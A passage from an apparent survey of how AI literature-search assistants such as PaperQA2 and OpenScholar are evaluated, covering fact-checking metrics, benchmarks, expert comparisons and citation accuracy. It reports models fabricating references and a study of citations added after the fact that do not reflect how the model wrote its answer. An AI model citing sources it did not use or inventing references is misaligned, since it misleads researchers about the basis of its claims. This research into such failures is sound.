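Min and colleagues tested this on model-written biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, split each biography into facts, annotators corrected the split, and other annotators looked for each fact in Wikipedia. When two people checked the same facts, they agreed on 88 to 96% of them. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. Perplexity attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not indicate whether a sentence was supported.

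Checking a single biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues automated the process. A language model splits the text into individual facts, a search program fetches passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a model judges whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best version of the automated process came within two points of the human score.

A program can get the total right while misjudging many individual facts, because the facts it wrongly accepts cancel out those it wrongly rejects. On ChatGPT's biographies, a version built on the small model LLaMA 7B was 0.4 points from the human score, while one built on ChatGPT was 6.8 points too high. But the ChatGPT version was better at identifying unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80 compared with 71. The LLaMA version would be better for ranking systems, and the ChatGPT version for warning a researcher about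 a specific claim.

### A cheaper checker

A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts. Comparing each fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks, which is expensive with a large model. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model with 770 million parameters, small enough to run them cheaply.

Its developers used GPT-4 to produce training examples in which support depends on several sentences at once. They split a claim into facts and had GPT-4 write, for each fact, two sentences that prove it only when taken together. For the fact "tarovel lowered blood pressure in people over 60", these could be "the trial enrolled only people over 60" and "blood pressure fell in the participants who took tarovel". GPT-4 then wrote one document that contains both sentences and supports the claim, and others that lack one of the sentences and don't support it.

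The developers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from documents that people had written. GPT-4 summarized part of a document in one sentence. The developers then deleted the sentences of that part one at a time and checked which facts in the summary still had support. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

MiniCheck, a model that checks whether a source supports a claim, scored 74.7% on about 13,000 human-labelled claims from ten collections, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. The whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. On answers to expert-written questions, probably the closest of the ten collections to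 a literature assistant's work, MiniCheck scored only 59.0% and GPT-4 only 59.2%.

Splitting claims into facts before checking them hardly helped. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points while doubling the cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points. A model can apparently check a sentence containing several facts without splitting it first. Splitting is still useful for finding which part of a sentence is unsupported, because MiniCheck returns one verdict for the whole claim and no explanation.

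### Trying the method on scientific sentences

Researchers developed most of these methods on biographies, news and encyclopedia articles. Min and colleagues also tested FActScore on ChatGPT's summaries of ten language-processing papers. The automatic score was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%, a larger error than the best versions of FActScore made on biographies. They warned that the method is unsuitable for nuanced or debatable facts.

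Splitting a scientific statement into separate facts can lose the qualifications that make it true or false. Suppose a trial of the drug tarovel included men and women, and blood pressure fell in the group as a whole but not among the women. The sentence "tarovel lowered blood pressure in women" is then wrong, but a careless split turns it into "tarovel lowered blood pressure" and "the trial included women", both of which the trial report supports.

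Splitting can also create nonsensical facts, such as "the doors are paint", which comes from a description of a motorcycle parked by "paint chipped doors" in a sample split in the instructions printed in *CLATTER* (2025). *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes scoring each split on whether its facts are complete, correct and free of overlap. *TriQua* (2026) keeps each basic fact together with its qualifiers. The prompt in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) has the model note conditions such as "Only in murine models" and check whether the claim is broader than the evidence.

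Claims that combine two papers cause a different problem. If one trial found that tarovel lowered blood pressure by 8 units and another found that a rival drug lowered it by 5, an assistant might write that tarovel works better. SciFact excludes such claims because each of its claims must be verifiable from a single source. MiniCheck compares the claim with each document separately and accepts it only if one document is enough to support it, so it should reject this one. ALCE joins the passages, so it could accept the claim because 8 is more than 5. A researcher would first ask whether the two trials had similar patients and doses, which neither method checks. Literature reviews depend on this kind of synthesis. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScholarQABench, which contains questions that need several papers and scores the long answers for citation accuracy.

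Much scientific evidence is in tables, where a model can copy the right number and give it the wrong meaning. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a model given a table of a baseball player's career statistics reported his 1,780 games as hits and his 1,562 hits as stolen bases. Both numbers are in the table, so a program that only looked for matching numbers would have missed the mistake. *SciLens* (2026) matches each part of a claim to a row, a column heading, a value and a unit, and records any arithmetic. However, it doesn't require proof of explanations, so if a claim adds a reason why a method ranks first in a table, the reason passes unless the evidence contradicts it.

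Standards differ on how much a reader may infer from a hedged finding. SciFact labels the claim "Bariatric surgery improves resolution of diabetes" as supported, but the quoted evidence reports a strong association between the two, which doesn't establish that the surgery caused the improvement. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to assume nothing beyond the text, and a strict rater would probably reject the claim. But a rater who used no outside knowledge would also reject the claim about fruit flies when the abstract says *Drosophila*. Raters need enough expertise to know which inferences are safe, and an automatic judge has to learn the same distinction from their labels.

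### When the source is wrong

These scores all compare a statement with a text without testing whether the text is right. An assistant that copied the misprinted 18 from the earlier tarovel review and cited the review would get full marks for attribution, citation recall and citation precision. It would also get a FActScore of 100% if the review was the chosen source. Rashkin and colleagues left source quality to other measures and described attribution as necessary but not sufficient.

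Newer checkers such as *DeepSciVerify* (2026), which reads a paper's abstract alongside the cited passage, have more context for judging support. They would still miss a misprint that appears in both the abstract and the passage.

Conflicting papers cause further problems for these methods. FActScore assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a Wikipedia biography but not for a collection of clinical trials. MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one document supports it, even if ten others refute it. Like ALCE, it gives the same verdict to a claim that the source contradicts and a claim that the source never mentions. SciFact's three labels distinguish these cases. The difference matters to a researcher because a contradiction is a reason to doubt the claim, while the lack of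 any mention may only mean that the search missed the right paper.

The scores also barely reflect what an answer leaves out. A summary that accurately reports tarovel's benefit but omits a dangerous side effect can have perfect citations, and FActScore would rate it above a fuller summary with one mistake. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts per answer and the share of declined requests alongside the score. Those figures would show when a system writes very little, but not whether it leaves out the most important finding.

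## 2023 to 2024: search agents are compared with human experts

The checks in the last section start from a source already found. A researcher with a question has to find the source first, and one keyword search often misses it. From 2023 developers built search agents to find sources and answer questions from them. At each step, a language model chooses whether to search again, read what it has found or write the answer. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organization in San Francisco, built PaperQA in 2023 and PaperQA2 in 2024. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested PaperQA2 against trained biologists and described its precision as superhuman.

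### How PaperQA2 works

PaperQA could find papers, gather evidence from them and write an answer. PaperQA2 can also follow citations, and it examines more passages with a stronger model. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo controls the process and chooses among these steps:

1. The controlling model turns the question into a keyword query, optionally with a range of years. It sends the query to services such as Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific papers, and by default takes twelve candidates. PaperQA2 skips papers whose full text it can't obtain and cuts the others into overlapping passages of about 9,000 characters.
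2. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. PaperQA2 keeps the 30 passages closest to the question.
3. A language model reads each of these passages separately, alongside the question. It summarizes whatever is relevant, without answering, and gives a relevance score out of ten. PaperQA2 re-ranks the passages by this score.
4. If a summary scores at least 8, PaperQA2 can collect the papers that its source cites and the papers that cite it, then rank and summarize their passages too.
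5. A language model writes a cited answer from the best summaries, 15 by default. Its instructions tell it to reply "I cannot answer" if they don't contain enough information.

The controlling model can go back and repeat steps. *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks* (2024), an engineering post about PaperQA2 by Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, describes a test question that asked which shape an amino acid takes inside mSandy2, a fluorescent protein. The agent's first query used most of the question's technical terms and found one paper. The agent then tried the broader query "mSandy2 chromophore structure and rotamers", which found two more papers and four relevant passages.

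Following citations can bring in hundreds of papers, so PaperQA2 keeps at most twelve at a time. It gives priority to papers linked to the most starting papers and drops any linked to fewer than a third of the starting papers. In one case, six relevant papers cited 463 works, 428 of which appeared in only one reference list. PaperQA2 kept the six works that appeared in three or more lists and filled the other six places with the most-cited of the 29 that appeared in two. The one-third rule had no effect in about three-quarters of these searches because they began from three papers or fewer, so a single link was enough.

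A summary is about a sixth as long as the original passage, so the answering model can draw on much more of the literature, but it never receives the original wording. In February 2024 FutureHouse checked 40 gene articles written by this method and found nine errors. In six of the nine errors, the answering model had confused one gene with another when it used the summaries. FutureHouse then had the summarizing model record the gene's name with each summary. The EMBL Librarian, described earlier, has less of this problem because it passes on a paper's exact sentences.

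### Questions that only one paper answers

To test the system, FutureHouse's staff and hired experts wrote LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions meant to be impossible for a model to answer from memory or from an abstract. They based each question on a minor finding in a paper from the previous three years. The finding had to appear in the main text but not in the abstract, and ideally in no other paper. Each question took some reasoning to answer and had plausible wrong options. Many writers tried their drafts on ChatGPT and searched Google Scholar for the answer to make sure the question wasn't too easy. The team excluded any question that an AI system or a person could answer from a different source.

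Each question also has the option "insufficient information", which is correct for some questions that the writers made unanswerable. Every other question has one known source, so testers can check both the system's answer and whether it cited the right paper. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) reports that FutureHouse published 199 of the questions and held back 49.

LitQA2 is a strict test of whether a system can find an obscure detail, usually in a single passage. A high score doesn't show that the system can weigh several papers that disagree.

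### Fewer wrong answers than the experts

FutureHouse recruited people who had a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They had up to a week to complete each quiz of 20 to 40 questions. They could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions. FutureHouse asked them not to use AI assistants but couldn't enforce this. Skarlinski and colleagues report results for eight experts. The researchers discarded a third round of quizzes because they no longer considered it a valid comparison.

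The counts below are per 100 questions, calculated from the reported precision and accuracy. The PaperQA row comes from running the 2023 settings on the same test.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA | 37 | 11 | 52 | 76.5% | 36.7% |
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| Human experts | 63 | 35 | 2 | 64.3% | 63.1% |

PaperQA2 gave about as many wrong answers as its predecessor but far more right ones, because it declined to answer less than half as often. Its precision was significantly higher than the experts', but the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The experts' own scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 15 points on both measures. FutureHouse's announcement, *PaperQA2* (Rodriques, 2024), nevertheless claimed that the system was more accurate than researchers.

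Nearly all of PaperQA2's lead in precision depends on its declining to answer some questions. If it had guessed on those questions and got them all wrong, its precision would have dropped to 66.0%, barely above the experts' 64.3%. If it had guessed at random among four options, its precision would have been a little over 70%.

The experts had little reason to decline to answer, whereas PaperQA2 had instructions to decline when the evidence fell short. FutureHouse paid the experts a fixed amount for each question they completed and a bonus for each correct answer, with no deduction for mistakes. A guess could therefore earn the bonus, while "insufficient information" usually could not. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive problem in tests of language models. If the experts had lost money for each mistake, they would probably have declined more often and had higher precision.

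"Superhuman" therefore fairly describes the share of PaperQA2's answers that were right, compared with experts who had an incentive to guess, but not the number of questions it got right. The result is still useful to a researcher who can't check every answer, because PaperQA2 gave a third as many wrong answers as the experts did.

The 85.2% precision is also in some doubt. FutureHouse used the first 147 questions while designing PaperQA2 and wrote the other 101 after most of the work was done. With GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy was almost the same on the old questions (64.4%) and the new ones (63.7%), which Skarlinski and colleagues take as evidence that they had not tuned the system too closely to the old ones. But precision fell from 91.3% to 81.8%, and it also fell by 10 to 11 points with Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new questions may simply have been harder, or the tuning may have improved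 the system's choices about when to decline only on the old set. Either way, about 82% is probably a better estimate of its precision on unfamiliar questions, which is still well above the experts' figure.

By the end of 2024 FutureHouse had also passed the experts on accuracy, though on an easier task. Narayanan and colleagues ran an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32 times per question and took the most common answer, ignoring runs in which it declined to answer or failed. It answered 89% of the 49 unpublished questions correctly. The task was easier because the agent searched a local collection of about 5,500 papers that earlier PaperQA2 runs had found for those questions, while the experts had to search the whole literature.

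The same team trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to use the search tools. They trained it first on a larger model's successful runs and then on its own, which raised its accuracy from 30% to 72%. They tested it on unpublished questions because some websites had copied the published ones without the marker text meant to keep them out of training data. Later models may therefore have been trained on the answers. GPT-5.4 did poorly from memory in the EMBL test, so if it was trained on them, it probably retained few.

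### Which steps matter, and where the right paper is lost

Skarlinski and colleagues removed or changed parts of PaperQA2 one at a time and retested it on LitQA2. Accuracy fell most sharply when they removed the step that summarizes and scores each passage. The step also needs a capable model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries. PaperQA used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this step in 2023, which may be one reason it declined to answer half the questions.

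A version that always searched, gathered evidence and answered in the same order was less accurate than the agent, but its precision was about the same. This fits the mSandy2 example, where a second search found evidence that the first had missed. The agent averaged 1.26 searches per question, so most questions didn't need a second search. Following citations significantly increased the share of questions for which PaperQA2 found the right paper, but the gain in accuracy was less certain (p = 0.069). Changing the software that extracts text from PDFs, or the length of the passages, made no significant difference.

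Precision was highest when the answering model received 15 summaries, and accuracy was highest when it received five. The team had expected the opposite. They reasoned that more summaries would raise accuracy by including the key passage more often, but lower precision by adding irrelevant text that distracts the model. Since accuracy equals precision times coverage, the system must have declined to answer more often with 15 summaries than with five. A large set of half-relevant summaries may make a model less likely to answer.

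But the effect was small. The results by model imply that GPT-4-Turbo with 15 summaries had a precision of about 87% and an accuracy of about 64%. The headline figures of 85.2% and 66.0% apparently come from the version with five summaries.

The engineering post has evidence on where the agent loses the right paper. For each question, LitQA2 records the key passage containing the answer. Skarlinski and colleagues took 95 questions for which the agent had found the right paper and checked how highly it ranked that passage. The embedding model, which compares passages by meaning, placed it in the top 20 for more than 95% of the questions. After the language model had scored the passages, nearly all the key passages that had made it through the first ranking were in the top five.

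PaperQA2 therefore rarely loses the right passage once it has the right paper. Most of the loss probably happens earlier, in the search. Two other findings also suggest this. Citation following helped most near the start of the process, and accuracy closely tracked the share of questions for which the right paper reached the answering model. The 95 questions can't be used to estimate how often the search failed, because the team chose questions on which it had succeeded.

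PaperQA2's accuracy rose significantly as the number of passages scored by the language model went from one to ten, and levelled off somewhere between 20 and 30. Scoring passages is the most expensive part of the system, which cost $1 to $3 per question.

### Gene articles compared with Wikipedia

LitQA2 tests single facts. To test longer writing, FutureHouse built WikiCrow, which writes encyclopedia articles about human genes. For each article, it calls PaperQA2 four times, to cover the gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, and another model call adds an overview. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

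Skarlinski and colleagues used WikiCrow to generate articles on 240 genes that already had a substantial Wikipedia article. Four experts then graded 375 statements, 171 from WikiCrow and the rest from Wikipedia, without knowing which of the two each statement came from. They checked whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited source supported it.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
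| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Supported, as a share of cited statements | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The grading rules may have put Wikipedia at a disadvantage. A statement counted as unsupported if its citation linked to a whole database where the reader would have to look up the fact, even if the statement was true. The team therefore separated poor citations from statements that went beyond their sources or contradicted them. WikiCrow had 12 statements of this more serious kind and Wikipedia had 26, so WikiCrow still did better when poor citations were set aside.

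Of the 40 statements that two or more experts graded, they agreed on 31. The experts judged only the statements in each article, so the comparison doesn't show which article left out more. The result also depends on the specific system as well as the general approach. According to Rodriques, the gene articles FutureHouse had produced with the original PaperQA were less accurate than Wikipedia's.

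### Searching for contradictions

FutureHouse also built ContraCrow, which extracts claims from a paper and uses PaperQA2 to check whether anything in the literature contradicts each one. It rates each result from 0 to 10, where 5 means a lack of evidence and 8 or more counts as a contradiction. In one case, a 2010 paper linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in colorectal cancer to longer survival, while a 2011 study linked them to shorter survival.

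The team first tested ContraCrow on statements made from LitQA2 questions, half of them true and half false. It wrongly flagged 7% of the true statements. Its overall accuracy was 73%, which implies that it flagged only about 53% of the false ones. It did much better on 42 claims that, as far as the team knew, nobody had studied, choosing "lack of evidence" 98% of the time.

ContraCrow then checked 3,180 claims from 93 biology papers and flagged 6.85% of them, or 2.34 per paper. It had wrongly flagged about the same share of true statements in the test, so at that error rate it could have flagged this many claims even if the literature contradicted none of them. Experts reviewed 100 of the flagged claims and agreed with ContraCrow on 70% of them. Either ContraCrow wrongly flags ordinary claims less often than LitQA2 statements, or the experts, who read its reasoning and the passages it cited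 before deciding, were too easily convinced.

Skarlinski and colleagues had the same worry, so they ran a second test in which experts judged 30 claims using only the retrieved passages. Pairs of experts agreed on 75.5% of the claims, but experts agreed with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. The team suspects that ContraCrow is overconfident. Its scores also did little to show which claims to trust, since experts agreed with 70% of the claims scored 8 and 70% of those scored 9 or 10.

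The paper still treats 1.64 validated contradictions per paper as a lower bound for the biology literature. ContraCrow probably misses many contradictions, which would make the true number higher, but the second test suggests the 70% is too high. A contradiction doesn't mean the original claim was careless. One flagged claim, from 1985, placed a protein in only one part of the cell, and later studies found it in others.

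### When the retrieved text is not enough

A search can return passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues call retrieved text "sufficient context" if it contains enough information to answer the question, and they found that models often answer without it. Checking for sufficient context separates two causes of error that precision counts together. When an answer is wrong, either the text was sufficient and the model misread it, or the search failed to find sufficient text and the model should have declined to answer.

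Models differ in how they respond to retrieved text. *EMBL AI Librarian* compares GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, each with and without evidence from the Librarian, on four parts of LAB-Bench, the collection of biology tests that includes LitQA2. These cover databases, laboratory protocols, DNA and protein sequences, and cloning (copying DNA into new molecules). The figures below are averages over the four parts, so accuracy does not exactly equal precision times coverage.

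| | Precision | Coverage | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 70.2% | 35.2% | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o with Librarian | 54.0% | 64.8% | 35.3% | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 85.9% | 50.5% | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with Librarian | 58.3% | 92.7% | 54.6% | 38.1 |
| Human experts | 83.0% | 88.0% | 73.2% | 14.8 |

With the evidence, GPT-4o declined to answer more often and gave about five fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, without giving fewer right ones. GPT-5.4 declined less often with the evidence, and gave about four more right answers per hundred but also nearly three more wrong ones. This raised its accuracy by the usual measure, but its score would have fallen if each wrong answer had lost it three points.

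The database questions come closest to testing how models handle insufficient context, because papers rarely contain the database entries they ask about. GPT-4o declined to answer more of these questions when given the Librarian's evidence. GPT-5.4 still answered about three-quarters of them, and its precision fell from 50.5% to 47.7%.

On the sequence questions, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 85.0% to 98.8% and its accuracy from 52.5% to 63.8%. The EMBL team attributes these gains to the Librarian supplying evidence the model had lacked. That may be true of some questions, but many are exercises, such as counting the pieces after an enzyme cuts a stretch of DNA, and a paper is unlikely to contain the answer. Having any evidence at all may have made the model more likely to answer. Its precision on these questions rose by less than three points.

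Small differences in all these results are unreliable, because only the runs without the Librarian included the unpublished questions.

### Figures, supplements and databases

The Librarian can't read figures or supplementary files, so the EMBL team left out the parts of LAB-Bench that need them. LABBench2, which Laurent and colleagues released in 2026, tests these skills more realistically. It has more than 1,900 tasks, including 168 open-ended literature questions called LitQA3. Some of these questions are reworded from LitQA2, but most are new, and reviewers checked each answer against its source.

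Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Web search and code execution helped a great deal on LitQA3 and on similar questions about patents and clinical trials, but less when the answer was outside the main text. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so some of these gaps may have narrowed.

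To separate reading a figure or table from finding it, the test gives the model an image of it, the whole paper, or only the question. The models read isolated figures well and tables even better. Their scores fell when they had to find the figure or table in a full paper, and fell again when they also had to find the paper.

Supplementary files were harder to use than the main text, even with web search. Laurent and colleagues suspect this is because the same kind of information may be in a PDF, a spreadsheet or an image.

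The 86 database questions were among the hardest in the collection, with or without tools. To answer one, a model must work out how a specialized database is organized, pick the right record from several with similar names, and copy the exact value.

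## 2024 to early 2026: cited answers drawn from 45 million papers

A LitQA2 question has a short answer in one paper. Researchers also ask broader questions, such as which molecular mechanisms link chronic inflammation to colon cancer. A good answer combines findings from many papers. OpenScholar answers such questions, with citations. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released it as a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

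### How OpenScholar writes an answer

The team first tried giving a model Google's search results. Lead author Akari Asai recalls in the University of Washington's announcement that the model might cite less relevant papers, rely on a single paper or pull in a random blog post. The team therefore built its own collection of 45 million open-access papers. They split the main text of each paper into 250-word blocks, 234 million in all, and put the paper's title in front of each block.

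OpenScholar searches three sources for each question. An embedding model trained on scientific text picks the 100 passages in the collection that are closest in meaning to the question. A language model also turns the question into keywords, and Semantic Scholar returns the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers that match them. A web search limited to academic sites adds up to ten results, in full text if the paper is open access. The published tests used an earlier version of the collection, which ended in January 2023, so newer papers could come only from the two live searches.

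These searches can return a thousand passages, and a second model, the reranker, reduces them to ten. The embedding model encodes the question and the passage separately, whereas the reranker reads them together, which is slower but better for judging whether the passage addresses the question. The ranking also favours highly cited papers and allows at most three passages from any one paper. Favouring cited papers probably makes the standard works in a field easier to find and recent papers harder to find.

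A language model then drafts an answer, citing the passages by number. The same model writes up to three sentences of criticism, for example that the draft covers only one type of experiment. If something is missing, the model writes a new search query and receives more passages. It revises the answer once for each criticism. Last, it checks for statements that need a source but lack one, and adds the citations.

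The team ran this process with several models, including GPT-4o and a much smaller one of their own, OpenScholar-8B. To make the small model, they had Llama 3.1 70B write questions based on 10,000 abstracts and answer them with the full process. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the drafts, criticisms and revisions that passed a quality filter. The filter compared each final answer with its first draft and rated the draft higher about 20% of the time, because the revisions were over-edited or repetitive.

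### A test for long answers

Asai and colleagues created ScholarQABench to score long answers. Its 2,967 questions were written by researchers who had a doctorate or were studying for one. For 100 computer science questions, experts listed the key points a good answer should contain. Experts wrote full answers to another 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. The paper's figure of 208 expert answers appears to combine these two groups. The other 2,759 questions (93%), in biomedicine and neuroscience, have no reference answer, so the test can measure how well an answer to them matches its citations but not whether it is right.

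The correctness score applies only to the 100 computer science questions. Key points make up 60% of the score, and an essential point counts twice as much as an optional one. If a question has two essential points and one optional one, an answer that covers one of each earns 36 of the 60 marks for key points. The other 40% is for length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts. A version of GPT-4o marks the answers. When two experts separately listed key points for the same ten questions, the scores based on their lists correlated at only about 0.6, so different experts would have rewarded somewhat different answers.

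For citations, the benchmark reports F1, which combines the citation precision and citation recall described earlier.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1: computer science | Citation F1: biomedicine | Citation F1: neuroscience | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 21.9 | $0.01 |
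| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 50.8 | 56.8 | $0.003 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 | $0.05 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

Nature Asia's press release on the *Nature* paper, *Computer science* (2026), reports that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o in correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5%. In the preprint's results, OpenScholar-8B leads the two systems by the same numbers of points, although the abstract gives 5% and 7%.

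GPT-4o had no search in that comparison. When the team put retrieved passages in its prompt, it scored 52.4, slightly above OpenScholar-8B, so most of the smaller model's lead had come from having documents to read. Adding the rest of the OpenScholar process raised GPT-4o's score to 57.7. OpenScholar-8B's strengths were its low cost and its citations, which were much better than GPT-4o's when both models had the same kind of passages.

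The lead over PaperQA2 is also less clear than it looks. PaperQA2's citations were about as good as OpenScholar-8B's in computer science and neuroscience, and better in biomedicine. Its answers to the 108 mixed questions averaged 167 words, compared with 579 for OpenScholar-8B. Answers earn correctness points for background and quoted excerpts that a short answer leaves out. Asai and colleagues also had to run PaperQA2 without paywalled papers, which may have weakened it.

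### Invented references and the experts' own citations

Both announcements of the *Nature* paper highlight that GPT-4o fabricated 78 to 90% of its references. To measure this, the team had the model answer from memory and list the titles of its sources, then checked whether the papers existed. In computer science, 78.7% of the references did not exist (4.5 of 5.7 in an average answer). In biomedicine, 94.8% did not exist (5.0 of 5.2), which is above the announced range. The same model fabricated only 20% of its references in the mental health reviews described earlier. The ScholarQABench questions are probably more specialized, but the two studies also requested and checked references differently.

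The figure is for a May 2024 model working without search, so it is a poor guide to the assistants researchers use now. OpenScholar-8B fabricated no references, as expected, since it cites by giving the number of a passage it has received. Its citations could still fail to support its statements.

Asai and colleagues describe OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with that of human experts. On the mixed questions, the experts' answers scored 44.4% for citation precision and 41.5% for recall, compared with 42.5% and 43.2% for OpenScholar-8B. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored a little lower on both. Taken at face value, the precision score means that more than half of the experts' citations failed, even though the experts had copied a supporting paragraph for each one.

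The measure is probably too strict. An automatic judge scores each sentence separately, so an expert who cites a paper once and discusses it for three sentences gets credit for only one of them. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate citation accuracy. OpenScholar matched the experts on this measure, but the result doesn't show how often either cited a paper that fails to support the claim.

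### What 16 scientists preferred

The experts who answered the mixed questions were 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who spent an average of 57 minutes on each answer. Sixteen scientists, including all 12 writers, then compared these answers with the systems' answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions.

The judges preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer in 51% of comparisons and the expert's in 37%, and called the rest ties. OpenScholar with GPT-4o won 70% of its comparisons and lost 23%. GPT-4o answering from memory won only 32%.

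The systems' answers were much longer, which may have impressed the judges. In the preprint, OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts'. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions in the *Nature* paper, against 424 for the experts. To test the effect of length, the team had GPT-4o shorten 50 of its OpenScholar answers to about 333 words. The judges preferred these or called a tie in 75% of comparisons, against 77% for the full-length answers, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

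The judges seem to have valued coverage most. They rated OpenScholar-8B's answers less well organized and less relevant than the experts' but more comprehensive. The team analysed 59 written explanations, of which 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations.

But the judges could prefer an answer that was wrong. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, and OpenScholar-8B cited 22 papers in an average answer, too many to check in that time. Asai and colleagues accept that the judges may have looked at the overall quality of the writing instead of carefully checking facts and citations. One judge preferred OpenScholar's answer on how to cool levitated nanoparticles for its detail, but complained that it cited theoretical papers for experimental techniques. Each expert answer took about an hour to write, so the study doesn't compare OpenScholar with a published review.

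Asai and colleagues list other limits. OpenScholar doesn't always find the most representative papers on a topic, can't use papers behind paywalls and sometimes makes unsupported statements, especially with the 8B model. ScholarQABench has few expert answers and no questions from the social sciences. Its key points often include background that the question doesn't strictly need, which favours models that write a lot of it. They do not claim that such systems can fully automate literature synthesis.

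### Citations added after the text

The team also removed parts of the process one at a time to see how much each contributed. These are the citation F1 scores on the computer science questions:

| Version | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full process | 47.9 | 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| Without self-criticism | 50.2 | 31.0 |
| Without the final citation check | 44.0 | 30.6 |

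Reranking mattered most for both models. Self-criticism helped GPT-4o but slightly lowered the small model's score. The final check raised both scores, by about 4 and 9 points.

The model runs that check on text it has already written. If a statement needs a source and has none, the model searches the retrieved passages for one that supports it and inserts a citation. Asai and colleagues describe no step that deletes a statement when no passage supports it. They write that they keep sentences that "lack citation-worthy statements". Read literally, that covers only sentences that need no source, but unsupported claims apparently stay in the answer too.

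A citation can support a statement but still be unfaithful, meaning that it didn't influence what the model wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use "post-rationalization" for a model answering from memory and then looking for a document that agrees. By their definition, citations that a separate step adds to a finished answer are unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model produced the answer.

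OpenScholar is a milder case because the model reads the retrieved passages before it writes, so the citation it inserts later may well point to the passage it used. The check doesn't test this, and citation F1 can't detect it because a matching passage raises the score whether or not the model used it.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to cite documents as part of its answer. They expected this method to be more faithful than adding citations afterwards, which they did not test. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave no information, so a model that relied on a document's content would have no reason to cite the added phrase.

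The model used the same phrase in its new answer in 63 to 70% of the repeat runs. In those runs, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when the researchers had chosen that document at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The model apparently often chose citations by matching words, at least among documents on the right subject.

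The researchers conclude in the abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A relevant document may also have contained some real support for the phrase. They tested a compressed version of one model on general-knowledge questions that it could often have answered from memory. Post-rationalization may be less common with details from obscure papers, which models remember poorly.

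If a source supports a claim, whether the model used that source matters little for checking one sentence, but it matters more when the evidence changes. For example, if the journal corrects the tarovel trial report from 8 units to 6, an assistant that takes its answer from the report will now give 6, but one that answers from memory may still give 8 and cite the corrected report. A model that starts from a conclusion and looks for a matching paper is also likely to miss papers that disagree.

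### Newer models and retrieval

By 2026, newer systems scored far higher than OpenScholar on citations. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports results for GLM-5, a model with roughly 700 billion parameters, on the biomedicine and neuroscience questions. The EMBL team gave the model retrieved evidence and had it write a cited summary from a single prompt, without OpenScholar's rounds of self-criticism.

| System | Citation F1: biomedicine | Citation F1: neuroscience |
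|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| GLM-5 with BM25 search of OpenScholar's collection | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5 with the Librarian | 73.8 | 79.4 |

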